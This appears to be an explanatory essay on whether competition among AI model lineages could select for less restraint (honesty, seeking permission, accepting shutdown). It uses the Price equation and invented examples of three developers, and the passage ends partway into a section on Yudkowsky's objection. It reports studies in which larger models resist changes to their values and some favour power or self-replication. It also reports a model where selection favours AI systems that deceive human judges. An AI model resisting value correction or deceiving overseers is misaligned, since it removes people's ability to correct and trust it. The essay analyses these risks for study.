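# Selection among Competing AI Lineages and the Direction of Value Drift

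## Value drift, lineages and selection

Value drift is change in what an AI system aims at, or refuses to do, from one generation to the next. It becomes a practical question once AI systems help build their successors, because each system then passes on some of its traits, but never exactly. In evolutionary biology, natural selection is the process by which the kinds that multiply faster come to make up most of a population, spreading their other traits along with them. The evolutionary argument about AI combines the two ideas. Accidental changes in values keep producing AI systems that differ a little, and competition lets some of them spread. If the ones that spread are those least willing to stay within human limits, AI as a whole becomes less willing to stay within those limits, without anybody having decided that it should.

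### How values change between generations

A new model seldom starts from nothing. Its developer may go on training the old model's weights (the numbers that a neural network learns), or have the old model write and grade the examples from which the new one learns, or set it to writing the training code. Something passes on even when a developer trains from scratch, as Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out, since developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked last time. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and his paper is the best-known statement of the evolutionary argument.)

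Suppose a model asks permission before it spends a user's money, and its successor learns the habit from a few thousand example conversations that the older model wrote. By chance, very few of them involve small sums, so the new model asks permission only for large purchases. No one intended this change, and in the next cycle chance could as easily make the model ask more often.

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) treats training on an earlier model's output as a kind of inheritance. It finds that the sampling step coincides with the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of neutral evolution in population genetics, in which each generation is a random sample of fixed size from the last and variants become more or less common by chance alone. Real networks also add errors and biases of their own, and the sequence generators in the study assigned probability to items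 they had never seen. Drift between model generations is therefore partly random and partly biased.

Experiments with chains of models show slow movement of this sort. In *Break Step* (2026), language models learned from their own output for several generations. For five of the eight starting models, perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model) had risen by between a third and about double after three generations. *Break Step* interprets this as consistent with errors accumulating gradually. The other three models lost coherence altogether. Perplexity is a property of text, though, and is very different from values.

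*The Moving Target* (2026) audits trust benchmarks across successive releases of open-source chat models. Over 40 generation-to-generation comparisons, scores moved up or down by an average of 8 percentage points, while a rough estimate of sampling noise is about 2.2 points. The newer model scored worse in 47.5% of the comparisons. Large changes split almost evenly between gains and losses are what one would expect from drift with no preferred direction. However, the audit pools several product lines, so it can't show that successive changes within one line are independent, and the developers were presumably changing a good deal on purpose.

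### Drift as a random walk

The simplest mathematical picture of undirected drift is a random walk. Restraint will serve as the example. It means behaviour that forgoes gains in order to stay within limits set by people, such as honesty, obeying permissions and accepting shutdown. Put it on a numerical scale, write $x_t$ for a system's score after $t$ cycles (a cycle being one round of building, deploying and replacing a model), and let each cycle add a random step:

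$$x_{t+1} = x_t + e_t$$

The steps $e_t$ are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Their sum also has mean zero, so the expected score after $n$ cycles equals the starting score. Squaring the sum gives the square of each step plus products of different steps. Each square averages $\sigma^2$, and the products average zero because the steps are independent with mean zero. The variance is therefore $n\sigma^2$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. For example, two coin-toss steps of plus or minus 1 have four equally likely totals, −2, 0, 0 and 2, with mean 0 and mean square 2.

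Twenty steps of standard deviation 1 thus give a spread of $\sqrt{20}$, about 4.5. If a thousand separate lines of AI systems started from the same score, their average would barely change after twenty cycles, but around a third of them would be more than 4.5 units from the start, about as many above it as below. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, assume that one AI generation lasts three months to a year, so twenty cycles would take five to twenty years.

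If the steps have a slight bias of $b$ per cycle, the average shifts by $nb$ after $n$ cycles, while the spread grows only as $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. The two are equal when $n = (\sigma/b)^2$. With a bias one tenth the size of a typical step, that takes a hundred cycles, so an unbiased random walk is a tolerable approximation for a while.

The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris raises a more basic objection to modelling descent as a random walk. Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI system that designs its successor makes large, strongly directed changes. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, therefore models descent as a one-way path through a branching tree of possible programs. The objection seems to apply more strongly to capability than to values. A design process that optimises the successor's test scores is directed with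 respect to those scores, but any change in the successor's honesty may well be a by-product. Zero-mean noise is a fair first guess for by-products, though still only a guess.

### Lineages, growth and restraint

A lineage is a line of AI systems in which each inherits weights, data, methods or design from the one before, and one cycle is one generation. Lo and Zhao define the term in much the same way, as AI instances that share a heritable policy, such as the members of a model family. They count compute rather than models, so an instance is a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model. This makes sense because a developer doesn't shrink when it replaces ten small models with one very large one.

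A lineage's growth factor is the amount of a resource (compute, money, users or running copies) it has after a cycle, divided by the amount it had before. Its fitness is its growth factor relative to its competitors'. Fitness doesn't measure quality, so a mediocre model with an excellent sales force can be very fit.

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sell models of about equal skill. Alder's model always asks before it acts outside its permissions, and it reports its own mistakes. Birch's model mostly does both. Cedar's model doesn't ask when the answer would probably be yes, so it finishes a few more jobs. The models' restraint scores are 2, 1 and 0, and each developer has 100 units of compute. These numbers are invented.

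| Lineage | Restraint | Compute before | Growth factor | Compute after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2 | 100 | 1.44 | 144 | 32.7% |
| Birch | 1 | 100 | 1.47 | 147 | 33.3% |
| Cedar | 0 | 100 | 1.50 | 150 | 34.0% |

Alder grows 4% less per cycle than it would have done with Cedar's habits, and Birch 2% less. That percentage is the cost of restraint, the share of growth per cycle that a lineage loses by showing it. All three developers had a splendid year. None of the three models changed at all. Yet the average restraint per unit of compute fell from 1 to about 0.986, because more of the compute now runs the less restrained models. That is selection: change in the make-up of a population because some variants grow faster than others. (The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary theory, separates this sorting effect from changes that happen inside the lineages.)

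The table is based on the assumption that restraint slows growth. If customers had paid extra for Alder's restraint, the average would have risen under the same calculation.

### The conditions for selection and the four premises

Nothing in the table depends on biology. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ; different types survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations. He argued that a population will evolve while these principles hold, whatever the mechanism of inheritance, and that the population can consist of molecules, cells or whole species. His more familiar 1985 version lists variation, heredity and differential fitness, which he called jointly necessary and sufficient. *Evolution and Natural Selection*,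 a textbook chapter by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, advises reading this version as a conditional, which leaves open whether any actual population meets the three requirements. According to *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), theorists still generally accept these requirements as a reasonable summary, although some dispute their generality, mostly over whether they should cover random drift.

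In 1970 Lewontin required success itself to be heritable, but in 1985 he required only the traits to be. The difference matters for AI because a model family could pass on its behavior faithfully while its growth depended on something else, such as a parent company with cheap electricity. Restraint would then be inherited and growth rates would differ, but the two would be unrelated, so selection would neither favor nor disfavor restraint.

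Applied to AI lineages, the evolutionary argument needs four premises:

1. Lineages differ in restraint.
2. Successors inherit those differences, at least in part.
3. Lineages compete for limited resources.
4. Less restrained lineages gain more of those resources.

If all four hold, the population as a whole loses restraint over the cycles, even though the changes inside each lineage are random and favour neither direction. Under selection alone, average restraint would stop falling at Cedar's level, because once Cedar's lineage had taken over there would be no differences left to select among. Drift keeps producing new differences, including systems less restrained than any that existed at the start, and selection determines which of them become common.

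Unlike the other premises, the third is not necessary for selection. Lewontin explicitly held that scarcity is "not integral to the argument". Two strains of bacteria in an excess of broth undergo selection if one divides faster, even though neither takes anything from the other. Likewise, in a booming market, Alder can lose share to Cedar while its own business grows. But when compute, investors' money and users are limited, Cedar gains them by taking them from Alder, and Alder may have to imitate Cedar or close. The argument therefore needs the third premise to conclude that restrained systems may disappear, rather than just become a small part of a large whole.

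The second premise can also fail if inheritance is too weak for a difference to last while selection works on it. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* therefore requires that variation stay within bounds. Harris expects advanced AI systems to design descendants that may have little in common with their parents after a single generation. If values changed that much in every generation, a 4% advantage would have no stable difference in values to act on.

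Most of the controversy is about the fourth premise. Hendrycks bases it on competition between companies and between states, and his reasons can be sound for some kinds of restraint and wrong for others.

None of the premises involves a motive. Cedar's staff never asked for a less restrained model. They released the version that completed more jobs, customers renewed, and the revenue bought compute. The model doesn't need to want to spread, either. Hendrycks gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat both. The fluke doesn't plan this; flukes that had this effect on ants left more descendants. He calls such behaviour "selfish", meaning only that it increases a thing's own propagation, often at the expense of others. The word has probably hurt his argument, because it invites the irrelevant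 reply that software has no self-interest. Lo and Zhao put it more neutrally, saying that systems whose behaviour supports more replication can become more prevalent.

### From Butler to the formal models

Samuel Butler, later a novelist, applied Darwin's ideas to machines soon after *On the Origin of Species* was published. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas of machine evolution, recounts that he got a copy while living in New Zealand. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler wrote that "subservience to the use of man" had done for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals, because people kept the useful ones and let the others die out. He thought humanity was creating its own successors, and that they would treat it kindly because they depended on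 people for repair, feeding and the "parturition of their young". Even so, the letter ends by demanding the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun.

In Butler's scheme people do the selecting, because people do the reproducing. J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Alletta Belin asked what happens when that stops. In *Artificial Life* (Farmer and Belin 1990, a preprint printed in 1991), they expected a new class of organisms to appear within fifty to a hundred years. Their closest existing example was the computer virus. Viruses already had recognisable lineages, but random changes to their code were almost always destructive, so they evolved through the programmers who rewrote them. Farmer and Belin expected a long stage in which people edit the designs of artificial organisms to suit themselves, followed by a stage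 in which the organisms edit their own. Economic and political pressure would drive this process, and competition with humans might follow. An AI lineage that reached the second stage would be self-sustaining if it could also obtain compute, copy itself and recover from failures without people's help.

In 2023 Hendrycks tied the idea to Lewontin's conditions and to the AI industry of the time, first in his paper and then for general readers in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*. By 2025 the idea was common enough that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) listed selection pressures among seven risk factors for systems of many AI agents.

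Mathematical models of selection among AI lineages appeared in 2026. In Harris's model, AI systems design their descendants while people decide how much compute each descendant gets, so people still control fitness. Without further assumptions, fitness need not rise over time in this model, and if deceiving the human judges increases a system's allocation, selection favours deception alongside genuine ability. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion to Lo and Zhao's paper, distinguishes selection among existing variants, learned improvements that successors inherit, and cases in which AI agents themselves decide where to search for improvements. Lo and Zhao quote Butler and return to his hope. In their model, dependence on people does favour AI lineages that help people, but only if people direct their support to the lineages that helped them. If people support all lineages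 equally, a helpful lineage bears the burden of helping while its competitors share the benefit.

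## How selection gives random drift a direction

In the invented example of Alder, Birch and Cedar, average restraint fell although none of the three models changed. Real models change from one cycle to the next, so any account of drift has to separate the effect of unequal growth among lineages from the effect of change within them. George Price found an equation that separates the two exactly. He presented it in *Selection and Covariance* (1970) as "a new mathematical treatment of selection in general", and economists have since used it to model the evolution of firms, according to *The generalized Price equation* (2020).

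### The Price equation

Let $q_i$ be lineage $i$'s share of all compute before a cycle, $w_i$ its growth factor and $z_i$ its restraint score. Let $\bar w$ and $\bar z$ be the compute-weighted averages of $w_i$ and $z_i$. The growth factor counts compute that stays in service as well as new compute. The derivation in *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* likewise counts an organism's own survival as well as its offspring.

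A lineage's new share is its old share times its growth factor relative to the average:

$$q_i' = q_i\,\frac{w_i}{\bar w}$$

Its next model may be a little more or less restrained, so its new score is $z_i + \Delta z_i$. The new average is the sum of new shares times new scores. Subtracting the old average and collecting terms gives

$$\Delta \bar z = \sum_i (q_i' - q_i)\,z_i + \sum_i q_i'\,\Delta z_i$$

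The sum containing $q_i' - q_i$ holds every score fixed and lets the shares move, so it is the effect of selection. The sum containing $\Delta z_i$ takes the new shares as given and lets the scores move. Biologists call this part transmission, because it records how far offspring differ from their parents. Putting the formula for $q_i'$ into both sums produces the usual form of the Price equation:

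$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

E is the average over all compute, and the covariance Cov(w, z) is the average of the products $w_i z_i$ minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive when the more restrained lineages tend to grow faster, negative when they tend to grow more slowly, and zero when growth and restraint have no linear relation.

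For Alder, Birch and Cedar, the products of growth and restraint are 1.44 × 2, 1.47 × 1 and 1.50 × 0, which average 1.45. The product of the averages is 1.47 × 1, so the covariance is −0.02. Dividing by 1.47 gives −0.0136, which is the fall in average restraint from 1 to 0.986. If chance also makes Alder's next model more restrained by 0.3 and Birch's less restrained by 0.3, and leaves Cedar's unchanged, the transmission term is 0.327 × 0.3 − 0.333 × 0.3, or −0.002. The two changes nearly cancel, leaving a small remainder only because Birch has become slightly larger than Alder. When changes average zero and are unrelated to how fast a lineage grows, the transmission term also averages zero.

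Random drift still matters, because it feeds the covariance. Price showed that the selection term equals a slope times a variance:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} = \beta\,\operatorname{Var}(z)$$

$\beta$ is the slope of the best-fit line when the lineages' relative growth factors are plotted against their restraint. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) connects this to Darwin's argument that selection needs variation in a trait and that the variation has to be associated with success. Drift doesn't determine the slope, but it keeps increasing the variance in restraint. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) explains that, in biology, unbiased change in transmission doesn't affect the direction in which the average evolves, though it can increase the variation. The slope sets that direction, and for a given slope,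 more variance means more change in each cycle.

Some theorists think the Price equation is empty. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues have compared it to advising a football team to score more goals than the opponent, which is correct but never helpful. Gardner answers that a child learning football does need to know this, and that the equation is meant to define selection, while prediction takes a model with real assumptions. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, concedes that the equation alone doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds of selection. It gives this cycle's change in the average from this cycle's variance, but next cycle's variance has to be determined separately.

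The critics are right that the Price equation alone does not imply that AI will become less restrained. That conclusion also requires an assumption about the slope and another about how variation arises.

If the trait in the equation is the growth factor itself, and successors inherit it perfectly, the change in average growth equals the variance of growth divided by its mean, so average growth can't fall. This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which Harris derives for a population without mutation before he turns to designed successors, for which it no longer holds. An investor who owned all three companies would see the portfolio's growth factor rise from 1.47 to 1.4704 in the same cycle in which average restraint fell.

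### Twenty cycles of drift and growth

In a simple model, every lineage starts with a restraint score of 0. In each cycle, each lineage's score changes by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model then multiplies each lineage's growth factor by $e^{-0.05x}$, where $x$ is its current score. One extra unit of restraint therefore lowers a lineage's growth factor by about 5%, and one unit less raises it by about 5%. The 5% figure is an assumption, since the real effect depends on what customers reward.

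Take the two halves of the cycle separately. During the drift step nobody grows, so the covariance is zero, and in a very large population the random changes cancel, so the average stays put while the variance rises by 1. During the growth step no score changes, so only selection acts. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $V$, multiplying the curve by the growth advantage gives

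$$e^{-(x-m)^2/2V}\cdot e^{-0.05x} = C\,e^{-(x-m+0.05V)^2/2V}$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $x$. The right-hand side is the same bell curve with the same width, moved down by $0.05V$. That is the Price equation's slope times variance, with a slope of −0.05.

In the first cycle the variance is 1 and average restraint falls by 0.05. In the second, drift has raised the variance to 2, so the average falls by another 0.10. After twenty cycles the total fall is

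$$0.05 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 20) = 0.05 \times 210 = 10.5$$

| Cycle | Variance | Fall in that cycle | Average restraint | Spread of pure drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | −2.75 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.00 | −10.5 | 4.5 |

The last column is the standard deviation $\sqrt{n}$ that random steps alone produce. For the first ten cycles the fall is smaller than this, and someone watching a single lineage would see noise. From about the twelfth cycle the fall exceeds the standard deviation, and by the twentieth it is more than twice as large. The fall grows roughly with the square of the number of cycles, because selection in each cycle acts on all the variation left by earlier cycles.

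Although the random steps have no preferred direction, the average falls when each lineage is weighted by its compute. When each lineage counts once, the average is still 0, with a spread of 4.5. Most people would encounter these systems in proportion to their compute, so the weighted average better reflects what they would see.

Halving the size of the random steps cuts their variance, and therefore the fall, to a quarter, or about 2.6 after twenty cycles, whereas halving the competitive disadvantage of restraint only halves the fall. A developer can weaken selection by keeping each model's values closer to its predecessor's, without changing anything about the market.

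The example also assumes that less restraint always helps growth, which can't be right, because a model that ignores every instruction has few customers. Rivoire and Leibler (2013), in *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution*, use the same rule of inheritance, the parent's value plus bell-curve noise, but let growth peak at an optimum and decline on either side. Suppose growth peaks at a restraint of −5, with a curve just wide enough to give the same 5% slope at the start. Average restraint then reaches about −3.7 after twenty cycles and settles at −5. Selection gives drift a direction in both versions, but in this one average restraint stops changing at the optimum. Whether that optimum is harmful depends on which behaviours sell, which the mathematics can't determine.

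### When there are only a few lineages

The figure of −10.5 assumes a very large population. A bell curve has unbounded tails, so in such a population there is always a lineage less restrained than those selection has already multiplied. In the example, the typical unit of compute after twenty cycles belongs to a lineage that has drifted further in the favoured direction than all but about one in 270. A population of thousands will include some lineages like this, but a population of five usually won't.

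Suppose there are five lineages that never fork, meaning that none splits into two that drift separately. Average restraint is then a weighted average of five numbers, so it can't be below the lowest. The lowest of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, which here is 1.16 × 4.47, or about 5.2. The expected fall is smaller still, at most about 4.6, because growth depends on a lineage's whole path, and the lineage that ends lowest isn't always the one that grew most. The outcome also varies a lot. There is a 1 in 32 chance that all five lineages finish above their starting point, in which case average restraint rises despite selection.

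Forking changes this. If a company releases its weights and three others build on them, one successful lineage becomes four, and each starts to drift from where the parent had reached. Biologists describe the resulting movement as a travelling wave, in which the extreme types at the front multiply until they make up most of the population and new extremes arise ahead of them. *Progress and open problems in evolutionary dynamics* (2018) compares two such models, and in both the front's lead over the average, measured in standard deviations, grows only as the square root of the logarithm of population size. Rouzine, Brunet and Wilke (2007), in *The traveling wave approach to asexual evolution*, predict that the speed of adaptation grows with the logarithm of population size until the population is extremely large. The steady acceleration in the table is therefore an idealisation. *The speed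 of evolution in large asexual populations* (2009) finds that infinite-population results describe a finite population only above a critical size, and that in continuous time the speed has no limit unless the model includes some effect of finite numbers.

For AI, this means that the number of separately drifting lineages matters mainly when it is small. Selection is absent with one lineage and appreciable with five, but going from a million to five million would hardly strengthen it.

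### Correction

Developers counter drift by testing each new model and training against behaviour they dislike. Suppose that in every cycle each developer undoes 20% of the distance between its model's score and the original standard of 0. The score is first multiplied by 0.8, then drift adds its random change, and then lineages grow as before. Rivoire and Leibler's model also allows for this correction, as a pull back towards a mean during inheritance.

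Multiplying every score by 0.8 multiplies the variance by 0.64. Drift then adds 1. The variance stops changing when

$$V = 0.64V + 1, \qquad V = \frac{1}{0.36} \approx 2.8$$

With this variance, selection lowers the average by 0.05 × 2.8, or about 0.14, per cycle, and correction removes a fifth of the accumulated decline. The two effects cancel when a fifth of the decline equals 0.14, so the average settles about 0.7 below its starting point. After twenty cycles it is nearly there, at −0.68, compared with −10.5 for the uncorrected population.

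In the Price equation, correction makes the transmission term positive, and the average stops changing when that term cancels the selection term. Frank (2011) derives the general form of this balance, in which the variance equals the transmission bias divided by the strength of selection. The numbers here fit this formula, since 0.14 divided by 0.05 is 2.8.

Other rates of correction give very different results:

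| Share of drift undone per cycle | Variance settles at | Average restraint settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | −0.13 |
| 20% | 2.8 | −0.7 |
| 10% | 5.3 | −2.6 |
| 5% | 10.3 | −10.3 |

Halving a modest rate of correction roughly quadruples the fall, because weaker correction leaves more variance for selection to act on and removes less of the damage. But even at 5% correction the fall slowly levels off, whereas without correction it has no limit. Selection at this strength is weak, so correction can contain it even when far from perfect, provided the correction never stops and aims at the right target.

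To limit drift, a developer has to compare each new model with a fixed standard. If the developer instead compares it with the previous model and undoes 20% of the latest change, the random steps shrink from 1 to 0.8, so the variance grows by 0.64 per cycle instead of 1. The average still falls by 6.7 in twenty cycles and has no lower limit, even though no two successive models differ greatly.

Tests may also miss part of what drifts. Suppose a tenth of the variance of each random change lies in behaviour that no test measures, while developers correct the rest at 20% as before. The unmeasured part drifts uncorrected, and selection acts on it. Average restraint is then about 1.7 below the start after twenty cycles and about 4.7 below after forty, and nearly all of the later fall is in the unmeasured part. Restraint would look stable on the developers' tests throughout.

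Lineages can also differ in whether they correct drift. Suppose 10% of the lineages in a very large population skip correction, and that skipping it saves no money. Those lineages spread out more widely, some of them drift far toward less restraint, and these grow fastest. After twenty cycles the uncorrected tenth holds about 72% of all compute, and average restraint has fallen by 7.8, even though nothing has gone wrong in the other 90%. With only one uncorrected lineage among five, the result depends mostly on luck, because that lineage is as likely to drift up as down. So the case for making everyone correct their models is much stronger when there are many lineages than when there are few.

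Even when selection favours restraint, it doesn't by itself eliminate unrestrained systems. Suppose customers favour restraint, so that unrestrained lineages grow 5% more slowly, and each cycle 1% of the restrained population becomes unrestrained by accident and never returns. In a classic result from population genetics, which Frank uses as his first example, the share of the disfavoured type settles at the rate of accidents divided by the strength of selection against it. Here that is 1% divided by 5%, so unrestrained systems remain a minority of one fifth of the population.

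### How long replacement takes

The worked example lets restraint vary continuously. For judging speed, two fixed types are easier to follow. An unrestrained type makes up 1% of the population and a restrained type the other 99%. If restraint costs 5% of the growth factor, the ratio of unrestrained to restrained compute is multiplied by 1/0.95 in each cycle. It has to go from 1:99 to 1:1, so the number of cycles is

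$$n = \frac{\ln 99}{-\ln 0.95} \approx 90$$

If restraint costs 50%, the ratio doubles each cycle and the answer is about 7. The calendar time depends on the length of a cycle:

| Length of a cycle | Restraint costs 5% (90 cycles) | Restraint costs 50% (7 cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| A week | 1.7 years | 7 weeks |
| Three months | 22 years | 1.75 years |
| A year | 90 years | 7 years |

If a lineage's growth factor falls by 50%, from 1.5 to 0.75, the lineage shrinks by a quarter instead of growing by half, and its owners will notice long before seven cycles have passed. A 5% reduction lowers the factor only to 1.425, which may well not show up in the accounts. The slow case is therefore less alarming and harder to detect.

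Initial rarity makes little difference because the time an unrestrained type takes to spread depends on the logarithm of its starting ratio. With a 5% advantage, a type that starts at one in ten thousand needs about 180 cycles to reach half the population, only twice as long as one that starts at one in a hundred. It then needs another 90 cycles to reach 99%.

Lo and Zhao prove a result of the same form for AI lineages that suffer random shocks. The expected time for the best-growing type to overtake another is at least the logarithm of its initial disadvantage, divided by its advantage in growth rate. In one example, human control over deployment has ended and full alignment lowers a type's growth factor by 5% per generation. Within 50 AI generations, the fully aligned type's abundance relative to its self-directed rival falls to about 0.077 of its starting value. Change is much slower in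 their simulations of a mixed population, because types near the optimum differ very little in growth. The median time to come close to the favoured mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour ranges from 600 to 2,200 AI generations.

Faster cycles speed up replacement only if restraint brings a disadvantage in each cycle, rather than a fixed disadvantage each year. If the disadvantage is 5% in each round of building and deployment, for example because every new model scores a little lower in the tests that buyers consult, then weekly rounds shorten replacement from about 90 years to less than two. If it is 5% a year because some customers leave, then replacing the model every week spreads the same loss over 52 cycles, and replacement still takes about 90 years. The weekly row of the table applies only to the first case, and market share seems unlikely to respond that quickly while contracts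 and data centres change as slowly as they do now.

The two-type calculation also assumes that the types breed true. In the drifting population, a lineage drifts about 9.5 units from its starting point in 90 cycles, many times the one-unit difference that carries a 5% disadvantage. By the time selection had finished sorting the types, lineages would no longer match their original types. One fixed type can slowly replace another only if inheritance is fairly faithful, so the continuous model is the better guide when inheritance is poor.

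### When selection does nothing

With a single lineage, selection has nothing to sort. Average restraint is that lineage's restraint, which after twenty cycles is 0 give or take 4.5, and no direction emerges. A world with one AI developer would still have value drift, but it would follow a single random walk. Variation can also arise within one developer, however. Frank explains in a 2012 paper that the transmission term can itself be split into selection and transmission one level down, as with individuals inside groups. If the sole developer trains ten candidates and keeps the one that earns the most, selection acts inside the lineage, and the change between its successive models is no longer random.

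Selection has less effect when lineages change together, even if there are many of them. Suppose developers train on the same data, or on each other's output, so that half the variance of each random change is common to all lineages. Selection can't act on the common half because it gives no lineage an advantage over any other, so the expected fall after twenty cycles is 5.25 instead of 10.5. The whole population also shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3.2, in an unpredictable direction. If the models are identical, the variance between them is zero and selection has no effect, however strong the competition.

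When lineages grow because of something unrelated to restraint, such as cheap electricity, the slope of growth against restraint is zero, and average restraint changes only by chance.

Chance can outweigh a real slope. In a small population, the covariance in any cycle will almost never be exactly zero, because some lineage gets lucky. Gardner therefore recommends, for many purposes, defining fitness as expected growth, which excludes luck. But an observer can see only actual growth. Lo and Zhao show that over $k$ generations the expected gap between the logarithms of two lineages' sizes grows in proportion to $k$, while chance fluctuations grow as $\sqrt{k}$. Selection therefore eventually outweighs chance, but this may take many generations.

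Suppose restraint shrinks a lineage by 5% relative to its competitor each quarter, while chance events such as product launches, outages and lawsuits make their relative growth vary with a standard deviation of 30%. The expected gap between the two would take about 34 quarters, more than eight years, to match the typical gap due to chance. After three years, the restrained lineage would have a 28% chance of being ahead. An analyst who saw it in the lead might reasonably but wrongly conclude that restraint helps a lineage grow.

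## Whether AI systems vary, inherit and multiply as selection requires

In the worked examples, each lineage had a single restraint score that its next model started from. Real AI systems have several layers. Different people change these layers at different times, and some last longer than others, so selection can affect some layers much more than others.

### Where AI systems differ in restraint

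An AI system is built in layers, and its restraint can differ at each one. The bottom layer is a base model's weights, which only a few companies can afford to train from scratch. Developers and their customers then fine-tune the weights by training them a little further on narrower material. The next layer is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model processes before every conversation. The last is the agent set-up, which determines the tools the model can use, how long it runs unattended, and which actions need a person's approval. If two firms rent the same weights from Alder and only one instructs the model to ask before deleting files, their products will differ in restraint.

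Most measurements concern the weights. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the preferences of 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as an AI receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had each model choose between pairs of them. They asked each question in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the first option. From the answers they fitted a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more reliably the model chooses that outcome over others.

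To test for power-seeking, they rated each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, separating coercive power, which requires physical force, from other kinds. Then they correlated the ratings with each model's utilities. The fitness test used outcomes in which an AI replicates. They scored each outcome by multiplying how closely the copies resembled the model by how much the copies' numbers grew.

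Utilities correlated moderately with non-coercive power, and the correlation did not change with capability, as measured by a standard knowledge exam. More capable models tended to be strongly averse to coercive power, though a few were not. The fitness correlations were also moderate, and above 50% for some models. Mazeika and colleagues call this part of their study preliminary. Their "fitness" also measures a preference, not a growth rate, so a model could prefer a world full of its own copies and still lose all its customers.

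In another test, closer to restraint, the team described futures in which the model's own preference between two outcomes had reversed, and checked whether the model disliked a reversal more when the original preference was strong. Larger models did so more consistently, so they were less accepting of changes to their values. With scale, models became more averse to force but also less willing to have their values altered, so restraint is probably several traits, and a single score like Alder's 2 doesn't separate them.

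All of these results come from asking models to choose between sentences. The team also checked whether the utilities predict answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. That is some evidence that the utilities guide behaviour, but far from enough to show what an agent does with a customer's files. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are also well out of date.

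The finding that may matter more for selection is that more capable models have more similar utilities, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the cause is pre-training on overlapping data. If the leading models all have much the same values, selection has little variation to act on. Products built on these models may still differ, however, because fine-tuning can change values deliberately. The same team shifted a model's utilities towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, and the change carried over to new scenarios. Prompts and set-ups are even easier to change.

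### What a successor inherits

Copying a model's weights is exact for practical purposes and far more faithful than any biological inheritance, but the copies all belong to one generation. The next generation arises through training, where inheritance is much less exact. Continuing to train the old weights probably preserves most of what they encode. Distillation, the training of a fresh model on the old one's outputs, passes on only what appears in those outputs. Sharing only data and methods passes on even less.

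Many differences never reach the next generation. When a customer fine-tunes a model and the developer later replaces that model, the customer's changes are lost unless somebody repeats the tuning. Similarly, an animal can pass on a mutation only if it occurs in the cells that make eggs or sperm. A customer's version affects later models only if its data or lessons get back to the people training them. But a firm can attach system prompts and agent set-ups unchanged to the next model because they are text and code, so a lax approval rule could remain in use through several sets of weights.

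Developers also inherit from one another. A company can build on a rival's published weights, train on a rival's outputs, adopt a published method or hire the people who invented it. Lineages then become hard to tell apart. Suppose such copying moves every lineage 20% of the way towards the industry's compute-weighted average in each cycle. In the twenty-cycle model of drift and growth, this holds the variance to about 2.8, and average restraint falls by 2.5 instead of 10.5. Restraint levelled off when developers corrected towards a fixed standard, but here it keeps falling because the average they all copy is itself falling by about 0.14 a cycle.

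Firms will more often copy whichever rival is doing best. Selection then works faster through copying than it could through growth. If customers like Cedar's shortcuts, Alder can adopt them next quarter, and the shortcuts become normal even if Cedar takes no customers from Alder.

### What counts as multiplying

A lineage's size is the compute it uses, so a larger successor counts as multiplication just as extra copies do. Lineages compete for a limited supply of chips at any given moment, because a chip running one model isn't running another. Developers also retire old models and move users to new ones, so most of the population turns over within a few cycles.

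Of the conditions for selection, AI systems fall shortest on the number of lineages. Perhaps ten companies train models at or near the frontier, most with one main line each. With ten lineages instead of five, the least restrained would be about 6.9 units below the start after twenty cycles of drift, and the expected fall in the average would again be smaller than that. Thousands of firms build products on those ten lines. Their prompts and set-ups vary widely, carry over from model to model, and succeed or fail separately. If selection on restraint is already happening, it is probably among these products, with the frontier weights changing mostly for other reasons.

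### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, thinks people invoke evolution far too readily. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), he used the Price equation to argue that limited resources and competitors who pass on their characteristics often produce almost no selection pressure.

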